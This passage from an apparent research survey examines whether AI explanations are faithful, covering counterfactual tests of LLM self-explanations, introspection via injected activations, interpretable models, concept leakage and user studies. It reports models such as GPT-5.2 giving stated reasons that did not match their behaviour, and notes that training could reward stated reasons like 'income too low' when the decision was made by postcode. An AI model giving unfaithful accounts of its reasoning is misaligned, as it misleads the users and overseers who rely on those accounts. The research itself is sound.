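Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. One came from a driving dilemma. A car with failed brakes is carrying two male doctors, a male executive and another man. It can continue straight into a barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are all crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, and explained that a car that can't brake should generally keep its course and not swerve into other people. Anyone who took this principle seriously would predict the same choice with the genders swapped, but in that version GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after giving a similar explanation.

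The women survived in both versions, which suggests that gender influenced the choice. But Mayne and colleagues ran each version only once per model, and a model with no preference would also reverse its choice about half the time by chance. Running both versions 50 times would show whether GPT-5.2 reliably spares the women.

The researchers labelled an explanation "highly misleading" whenever all five predictors were wrong with it, without requiring that any of them had been right before reading it. Some of these explanations may therefore have failed to correct an existing error rather than caused a new one. The figure is still far too high to come from five predictors making unrelated mistakes. If each were independently wrong 20% of the time, all five would be wrong on only about three pairs in 10,000 ($0.2^5 = 0.00032$). Their errors must have had a common cause, such as the explanation,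 a shared assumption or an erratic answer from the model under study.

Erratic answers only partly explain why predictions fell short, at least for the two models that the researchers ran repeatedly. A predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78% for one model and 91% for the other, but the actual gains were 36% and 35%.

### Good predictions from the wrong cause

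An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well while naming the wrong cause. This is more likely when researchers test the explanation on counterfactual inputs chosen from real records, because those records preserve the correlations that make a false explanation look right.

Suppose an auditor tests "income under £30,000" as an explanation of a refusal by the bank that really decides by postcode. She draws 100 similar applications from the bank's files. In 45 of them, the income is still under £30,000 and the postcode is still a refused one. In 40, the applicant earns more and also lives in an approved area. The income explanation gives the right prediction in all 85. It fails only in the other 15, where either the income or the postcode has changed but not both. If predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation, the gain is

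$$\frac{0.85 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 0.50$$

This false explanation would score above the average for every model that Mayne and colleagues tested. If the auditor used only the 15 revealing applications, accuracy with the explanation would be zero. If accuracy started at 50%, the gain would be −1, the lowest possible from that starting point.

The explanation and the bank's model are the same in both results, so the gain can't be a property of an explanation alone. A researcher who reports it should say what it was measured on. The pairs Mayne and colleagues used could differ in one detail or two, and reporting the two kinds separately would help. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000, and its explanation gave her job as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a black, divorced woman with the same job. The explanation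 mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it was incomplete, but both details changed at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

In a test on one Qwen model, the gain shrank as the two cases differed in more details. An explanation of one refusal may therefore predict the model's decisions well only for similar applicants, as we would expect of an idealisation with a limited range.

The result also depends on the predictor, because more accurate predictors gained less from explanations. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of 23%, while Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, a gain of 34%. The study included no human predictors, so it doesn't show that a loan applicant would benefit as much as either model. When the explained model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and 12% to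 20% with one. Some of the gain may therefore come from making predictors less likely to expect a change, which an explanation could do without identifying the right cause.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

Mayne and colleagues recognised that any sensible explanation might help predict what a model will do, so they replaced each model's explanation with one that a model from a different family wrote when giving the same answer to the same case.

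| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with borrowed explanations | Share of gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The researchers emphasise that a model's own explanations were better than other models' in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and that this is unlikely to be luck. It seems at least as important that about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that played no part in the decision, as the last column, calculated from their figures, shows. Perhaps the models have learned similar rules of thumb about heart disease and salaries, so an account of one model's decision is a fair guess about another's. Nisbett and Wilson's observers had likewise matched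 the participants' reports without seeing the file. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, only the small remaining advantage could be evidence of self-knowledge.

One example shows where that advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation was mainly that she had joined recently, and Sonnet's was mainly that her salary was low for her age and education. When the researchers changed her record to show longer service and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 switched to "no" and Sonnet stayed with "yes". All five predictors got a model's new answer right when they were given that model's explanation, and wrong when they were given the other model's.

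Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Some of the advantage could come from the model's private reasoning text, but the Gemma models have no such text and still showed one.

A simpler possibility is that a model's explanations fit its behaviour because both reflect the same learned associations. A model that has learned to associate short service with resignations will tend to mention short service and to base its answers on it, without inspecting its own workings. The comparison also favoured the models' own explanations, because the borrowed ones came from writers who were justifying their own answers and had no information about how the other model tends to answer. A fairer comparison would use explanations from a writer that had first studied hundreds of the model's answers.

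### Comparing a model with a well-informed outsider

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than accurate self-prediction alone, though the second model might have been worse at learning from the records.

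Song and colleagues found the opposite with grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so they could compare those probabilities with the model's stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical. The judgements matched the model's own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

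A model's report about itself can also be correct because the answer is visible to everyone. Comsa and Shanahan found that, after writing a sentence, a model could identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But in a follow-up test, a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) concludes that the model was using cues in the text that any reader could use.

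### Injected thoughts

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a model's activations and checking whether it reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told models that he might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected any. On some trials he added a pattern of activations representing a concept, such as text in capital letters. On control trials he added nothing, to check whether models would claim to detect a thought anyway. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. Claude did so before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept. It also described the injected thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that this may be an embellishment with no basis in its internal state.

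*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test and prints its instructions, in which a researcher tells the model that half of the trials will include an injected thought. This makes the question clear, but it also gives the model an explanation it could repeat without having detected anything.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report on its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state, so that changing the state changes the report. The influence must stay inside the network, so the model can't infer the state from odd words it has already written. And the report must come from a representation of the state itself, not from a direct translation of the state into words. The last condition is the hardest to test. A model with the concept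 "capital letters" injected may write about capital letters simply because the injection makes those words more likely.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies stricter controls to two kinds of experiment. In the first, models had appeared to predict labels that researchers had derived from their activations. Programs that saw only the input text did just as well, so the task didn't require access to the activations. In the second, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but they couldn't reliably distinguish it from manipulation of the input. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models detect that something is unusual but not that it is internal.

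A model could correctly name an injected concept without any representation of its own state, because it may detect something unusual while the injection also makes the concept's name more likely. The usual control for this kind of detection is to inject a random pattern of the same size. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two patterns of equal size can disrupt a network to different degrees, so the control should also match the amount of disruption. It also finds that few studies compare the model with an independent observer.

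Later work hasn't settled the question. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that its results neither support nor refute privileged access in models without extra training. It suggests testing for this by training a different model to predict the first one's responses, as Binder and colleagues did.

A model that reliably detects injected concepts might still be unable to explain why it refused a loan. It could detect "postcode" among its activations without being able to identify the postcode as the reason for the refusal. To test for this more useful ability, researchers would have to change what determines the model's decisions and see whether its stated reasons change to match.

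Training might improve those reasons. Mayne and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuned models became better at putting internal information into words, and they suggest using their measure as a reward. The choice of counterfactual inputs would then matter even more. If the reward came from the bank's ordinary files, where income and postcode usually change together, training could teach the model to write "income too low" even if it had based its decision on postcode.

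## Would models built to be understood remove the problem?

The bank could avoid that risk by replacing its model with a short list of rules for deciding loans. Anyone can follow such a list and see which rule produced a refusal, so there is no separate explanation to test. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that readable models should replace unreadable ones wherever a decision can seriously harm someone.

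### The argument for replacement

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. By an "explanation" she means a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Her argument runs as follows:

1. If the imitation matched the black box completely, we could use the imitation and discard the black box.
2. If it doesn't match completely, it is wrong about some cases.
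3. We don't know which cases. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, so we can't trust what it tells us about any particular decision.
4. When someone's liberty or health is at stake, we should therefore use a readable model from the start, because its explanation is the calculation itself.

Rudin adds that an imitation can predict a model's output well and still misdescribe how the model calculates it. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Because all three are correlated, an imitation could do well with the rule "predict arrest if the person is black". Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race,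 though COMPAS might not depend on it directly.

The argument is strong against imitations of a model, such as LIME's weighted sums, but many explanations aren't imitations. The statement "A higher income would not have changed this decision" can be entirely true even though it couldn't replace the bank's model. The third step also fails if somebody has tested the imitation and found where it goes wrong.

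### Three rules against 130 factors

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. From records in Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced this alternative:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
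4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Trying every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but CORELS found the best one in under a minute by using mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of the lists.

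A short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. If they mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. And a judge can see what the list leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

However, COMPAS is a poor example of a complicated model. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin believes it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that three public rules can do as well as a secret questionnaire, but her claim about complicated models needs other evidence.

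### Does accuracy suffer?

Rudin's claim is mainly about tables of data whose columns mean something, such as income or number of arrests. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Her team found errors in the data partly because they could read the results, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

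She also offers a theoretical reason. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and a larger collection of such models is more likely to include a simple one. She presents this as a hypothesis. It seems plausible for loans and arrests, but even a large collection of accurate models might contain none that a person could understand.

Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage for photographs and sound, but she points to one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It is roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. Nobody has built a readable equivalent of a large language model. Madsen and colleagues add that most companies lack the expertise to design readable models, so they have to choose between basic ones, such as decision trees, which aren't competitive,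 and off-the-shelf language models.

Rudin suggests banning a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only if an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring its owner to report how well readable models perform. Both rules permit a black box where no readable model is good enough, and its explanations still need testing.

### Forms that look readable

Many supposedly readable models are only partly readable. Madsen and colleagues give the example of neural modular networks, which answer a question by writing a small program such as "find-max-num(filter(find()))". The program looks clear, but each step is another neural network, and there is little guarantee that the step called "filter" actually filters. The bird classifier has a similar weakness because a network calculates how similar two patches are, and it may be matching something other than the beak that a person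 notices.

A true reason can also mislead. Rudin describes a loan model that refuses anyone who meets any of a long list of conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades". The bank has to show a refused applicant only one condition that she met, since that one was enough to refuse her. But if she met two, fixing that one won't get her the loan, so the bank would need to list every condition she met.

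### Concepts that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are designed to combine a deep network with readable reasons. One network scores the input on a list of named concepts, such as "black wings" and "medium-sized" for a photograph of a bird. A second network predicts the species from those scores alone. People have to label the training photographs with the concepts as well as the species. A user can correct a score and see how the answer changes. For example, a radiologist could correct the score for bone spurs if the model missed them in an X-ray.

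The scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the bank builds such a model with the concept "steady income". For applicants with a steady income, the first network learns to output 0.93 if they live in an approved postcode and 0.97 if they live in a refused one. A person reads both scores as "yes". The second network can refuse everyone above 0.95, so the model still decides by postcode. If a bank employee then set an applicant's score to 1 to confirm her steady income, the model would refuse her.

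Real models do something similar. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which the concepts were uninformative about the answer, yet the model still predicted it accurately. Checking that the concept scores are correct doesn't rule this out, because accurate concepts can leak too, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as

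$$\Lambda = \max(\text{model's accuracy} - \text{best accuracy possible from the true concepts},\ 0)$$

If the true concepts allow at most 75% accuracy and the model reaches 90%, the extra 15 points must have come from other information. A result of zero is less informative, since a model can leak and still do worse than the best possible predictor using only the true concepts. According to the paper, human corrections can also make a leaky model less accurate, because they overwrite the extra information.

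One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to the second network. In the bank's model, 0.93 and 0.97 would both become "yes". Other researchers have instead replaced each score with a longer list of numbers to regain accuracy, but according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this tends to increase leakage.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because people rarely manage to list every concept that matters. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody thought to include "scales". In Espinosa Zarlenga's tests on bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost the most accuracy when concepts were missing. This counts against Rudin's hope that models can be readable without losing accuracy, at least for images. He proposes allowing leakage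 but training the model to answer well when a person has set all the concepts correctly.

That would make the model more useful to the radiologist, but it wouldn't give the bank's customer a more accurate explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. This seems wrong for a strict bottleneck. Its second network receives only the listed concepts, so they account for its answer, even if a better answer would have needed others.

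### Building the test into the model

Madsen and colleagues think both camps have failed, since models meant to be readable have often turned out to be only partly readable, and explanations added afterwards keep failing their tests. They describe three alternatives, all of which train an otherwise ordinary network with explanation in mind. One is to train a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. This can go wrong if a second network picks out the important words and passes only those on, because the second network may work out the answer itself and signal it through the words it picks. Another is to have models explain themselves, which Madsen and colleagues consider dangerous without solid evidence that the explanations are faithful. The third and most developed is to design a model so that people can easily measure how faithful an explanation of it is.

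Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, built a model for tests that delete the words an explanation ranks highest. Hooker and colleagues had trained new networks for such tests, but Madsen and colleagues trained the model itself to handle missing words. During the final stage of training, they left half of the texts in each batch whole and masked a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all. They could then mask any words and test the same model that people would use.

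In this test, an explanation counts as faithful if masking its top-ranked words lowers performance more than masking random ones. For one set of film reviews, the extra drop in performance, averaged over all amounts of masking, was about 12 percentage points for plain gradients and 52 for a method that masks each word in turn. One variant of gradient multiplied by input scored −4, worse than random. The best score, 56, came from a program that searches for the ranking that does best on this test, so it isn't independent evidence that the ranking is faithful. Methods that separate the words for an answer from those against it also have an advantage, because masking only the words for it can push the model to the opposite answer.

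The masking didn't reduce accuracy on 16 classification datasets, though training took up to about twice as long and was sometimes unstable on artificial puzzles. The researchers used two sizes of RoBERTa, a model much smaller than today's chatbots, and didn't test models that write text. The test shows only which words mattered, not how the model used them.

### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the mechanism itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, up to 999 in every 1,000. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

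For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Ablating them severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. The circuit that determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

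The researchers' best evidence is that they correctly predicted when the model would fail. In Python, a list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets. The circuit for this task averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 items of text gives 2/10 = 0.2, and a flat list of the same length gives 0.1. But a nested list of 40 items gives 2/40 = 0.05, which is lower than the value for the flat list. If this account was right, the model should fail on long nested lists, and it did. The researchers also caused errors by adding an unmatched bracket in a comment. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, which suggests that they use a related mechanism.

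Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, and each took about a day. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, and accept that full confidence would require a test like causal scrubbing. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of individual non-zero weights had an identifiable role, far more than in ordinary models.

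These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers haven't managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They say it will be infeasible to build a leading model this way. They have also tried training a sparse model as a translation of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other kind. They tried this on two tasks and call the results preliminary.

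### Training a model to keep facts readable

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, starts from the false claims that natural language autoencoders make about activations. In artificial stories where he knew every fact, the paired models regularly developed private codes, in which the rebuilt activation depended on a false word. Retraining the pair to avoid such errors didn't work, so he changed the model they describe. While it trains, small extra predictors try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their errors count against the model:

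$$\text{loss} = \text{error in predicting the next word} + w \times \text{error in reading the chosen facts}$$

Here $w$ sets how much the chosen facts matter. Afterwards he discards the predictors and trains a new probe, in case they and the model had adapted to each other. The new probe can then check an autoencoder's claims against the activation.

In the artificial stories, new autoencoders described the chosen facts almost perfectly. Dingeto also tried the method on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, where the facts were whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. A probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a model without the extra training. When a program edited the descriptions to include false words while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible, the figures were 95% with the extra training and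 51% without it. The descriptions remained poor, as only 44% of the words they mentioned had appeared in the text, up from 6%.

Tracking 64 words raised the model's prediction error by 0.010 nats, so the model gave the correct next word about 1% less probability on average. This difference is too small to distinguish from zero. Tracking 512 words raised the error by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowered that probability by 13% to 18%. The readability also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developer continues the extra training that produced it.

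Dingeto acknowledges that the method verifies what an activation stores but not whether the model uses it. Overwriting the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so the readable facts may have had little effect on its answers. The benefit was also limited to the chosen words. For other words, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model (66% against 70%), so a developer would have to know before training what an auditor would ask about.

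## How do untested explanations mislead the people who use them?

Patients, doctors and loan applicants already receive explanations that usually nobody has tested against the model, and these can harm the people who rely on them. For example, the bank's model might refuse an applicant because of her postcode, while the explanation given is "income too low". The loan officer may find that reasonable and confirm the refusal, even though she would have repaid the loan. The applicant may misunderstand how the model works and spend a year looking for a better-paid job that makes no difference. Both may also wrongly believe that the decision was fair.

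These harms can occur separately. If the applicant couldn't have repaid the loan, the refusal was right, but the explanation still gave her a false picture of the model. Researchers have mostly studied whether explanations lead people to accept wrong answers, which is the easiest harm to measure.

### Empty reasons and misread charts

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked people at a photocopier whether they could go first. When the experimenter had only a few pages, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, and 93% agreed when the experimenter added "because I have to make copies". That phrase gives almost no reason, but it worked about as well as a real one (94%). When the experimenter had more pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none.

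*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which people saw recommendations from a nutrition app. Explanations that contained no information about how the app had chosen its recommendations produced about as much trust as real ones.

Experts can be too trusting as well. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about popular tools for explaining models, including SHAP. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

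In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged product reviews and answered logic questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. People did no better with explanations than when the system showed only its confidence.

Written reasons from language models can have the same effect. The iStart trade-press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of people who screened real entries to a social-impact competition. They made better decisions when they saw a language model's recommendation alone. Adding the model's reasons made them follow the recommendation more often but didn't improve their decisions.

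### Melanoma or a harmless mole?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments of this kind. In it, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. A classifier also diagnosed each photograph, and was right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only this diagnosis and the classifier's confidence. Other groups also saw a heatmap, a set of similar photographs or a written explanation.

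GPT-4V, a different model from the classifier, wrote the explanations. It described features of the photograph that fitted the classifier's diagnosis but, like the bank's text generator, it had no information about how the model it was explaining had reached its decision.

The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, once they had the classifier's help:

| What participants saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
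|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Because the classifier was right ten times out of 12, the written explanations still came out ahead on average:

$$\frac{10}{12} \times 13.4 - \frac{2}{12} \times 21.1 \approx 7.7 \text{ points}$$

The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by about 4.8 points. (The differences in overall accuracy between the four kinds of help weren't significant, although the extra loss from written explanations when the classifier was wrong just was, with p = 0.035.)

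The advantage depends on having a good classifier. Compared with the bare diagnosis, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a worse classifier, the explanations would do more harm than good once it was right less than about 58% of the time. A patient who reads a fluent explanation usually doesn't know whether the model is that accurate.

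In one case the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented a feature and more often presented an ambiguous one as clearly meeting a medical criterion. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT account of the published study, Zewe adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

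Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of typing their own diagnoses from a photograph. Without help, the doctors' first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the classifier's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The diagnosis alone helped most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7), though this difference could be due to chance. Wrong suggestions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, which the researchers attribute to their expertise.

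Much of that result has a simpler explanation, which is that doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a doctor abandons her own wrong diagnosis for the classifier's wrong diagnosis, her accuracy stays the same, so the switch doesn't count as harm on this measure.

Better evidence that expertise helps is that 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors relied more on the classifier. But when doctors saw the classifier's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, more of them were right only on cases the classifier also got right. Their share rose most, by 19 percentage points, with written explanations.

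*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI system was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the system was wrong.

### The "Persuasion Paradox" and its revision

In April 2026, Cohen, Feng and colleagues claimed to have found a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations increase people's confidence without making them more accurate. The revised paper, now called *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, keeps the most striking figures but draws a more cautious conclusion from them.

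In one experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing picture in a pattern. They answered once alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Seeing the system's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

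In the second experiment, the researchers divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone and the others received different kinds of help from an AI system. Each student attempted ten puzzles, and the system's answer was wrong on four. Students who read a language model's explanation rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time. Students who saw the system's estimated probability for every option did so 37.5% of the time.

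In counts, that is 13 of 80 answers compared with 30 of 80. A test across all four groups that had help gave p = .055, just above the usual 5% threshold. This isn't evidence that the kinds of help are equally good, since groups of 20 can easily miss a real difference. The comparison also calls for caution because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised puzzle-solving network, and one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

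The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with 80 students in four groups. The system was again right on six questions out of ten, so a student's overall accuracy is

$$0.6 \times \text{agreement when the system is right} + 0.4 \times \text{recovery when it is wrong}$$

where recovery means rejecting the system's answer and choosing the correct one. This time, explanations helped a great deal:

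| Help with LSAT questions | Agreement | Recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students with the language model's explanations did better than the model itself, which was right 60% of the time. The gain in overall accuracy is clear, but the gain in recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for both, which is probably a copying error. Even in the best group, students failed to correct more than half of the system's mistakes.

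### Explanations a reader can check

An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A student who reads "the argument assumes that all the witnesses were honest" can check the passage to see whether it does. In the visual puzzles, students had to translate sentences about shapes back into pictures, which Cohen and colleagues suggest is harder. They admit that the results may differ for another reason, because the LSAT experiment also used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.

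Other evidence supports the idea that explanations help when people can check them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which participants decided whether to accept a model's verdict on a claim and could click to read two passages of evidence. Participants relied on wrong verdicts no more with explanations than without them, and they often used the evidence to catch an explanation that was persuasive but misleading.

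Doctors may benefit for the same reason. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used radiology cases to compare a language model's diagnosis alone, its list of possible diagnoses and its step-by-step reasoning. In LMU Munich's announcement, Boj Friedrich Hoppe, one of the researchers, emphasises that doctors must be able to follow the reasoning and judge the recommendation critically.

People aren't very good at knowing which explanations they can check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats. They kept the 27 of 140 problems that it solved correctly in every format, then added a single error to some of the solutions. Fifty participants recruited in university classes looked for the errors and later chose their favourite format.

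| Format | Chosen as favourite | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
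| Answer without reasoning | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain reasoning better. Some of the numbers behind this are small. The favourite format beat plain reasoning by 13 votes to 11. Each participant looked for errors in only one problem, so false alarms were probably about 2 in 26 for plain reasoning and 5 in 24 for the format that breaks a solution into smaller problems, a difference of three answers. The gap in locating errors between plain reasoning and a plan is much larger and more convincing. But the format with smaller problems did nearly as well as plain reasoning, so structure in itself doesn't seem to explain the gap. The tests also differed somewhat between formats, because the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two of them.

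All of these readers were checking whether the answer was right, not how the model reached it. Someone who adds 5 + 12 + 13 can confirm that a triangle's perimeter is 30, even if the model found it another way. A refused applicant can confirm that she earns £24,000, but not that the bank's model refused her because of her income. To test that, somebody has to change the income on her application and run the model again.

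### Is the harm from persuasion or from falsehood?

An explanation can be persuasive and faithful to the model and still mislead. Suppose a classifier diagnoses melanoma because a mole has an irregular border, and the patient sees this explanation. If the mole is harmless, the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its diagnosis, but it also makes the wrong diagnosis convincing.

An unfaithful explanation can also lead people to right answers. GPT-4V had no information about how the skin classifier worked, but when the classifier was right, GPT-4V's explanations improved people's accuracy more than anything else did. The experiment can't separate the effects of persuasion and unfaithfulness, because the written explanations were both more fluent and less connected to the classifier than the GradCAM heatmaps, which are calculated from the network itself.

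*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) surveys earlier work and finds that researchers who study persuasiveness usually measure it as an outcome and seldom vary it to see how decisions change.

To isolate the harm of unfaithfulness, researchers could keep the words the same and change only whether they are true. The two banks would make a suitable experiment. Both print "income too low", but one model decides by postcode and the other by income. The sentence is equally persuasive in both cases because it is the same sentence. Researchers could ask refused applicants which change would get them a loan, make that change and run the model. The share of applicants with a false belief about the model would be

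$$\text{share who believe the sentence} \times \text{share for whom it is false}$$

Making an explanation more persuasive increases harm only if the explanation is false. If 80% of applicants believed the explanation, 80% would be misled at the postcode bank, where it is false, and none at the income bank, where it is true. Rewording the explanation so that 95% believed it would mislead more of the postcode bank's customers and correctly inform more of the income bank's.

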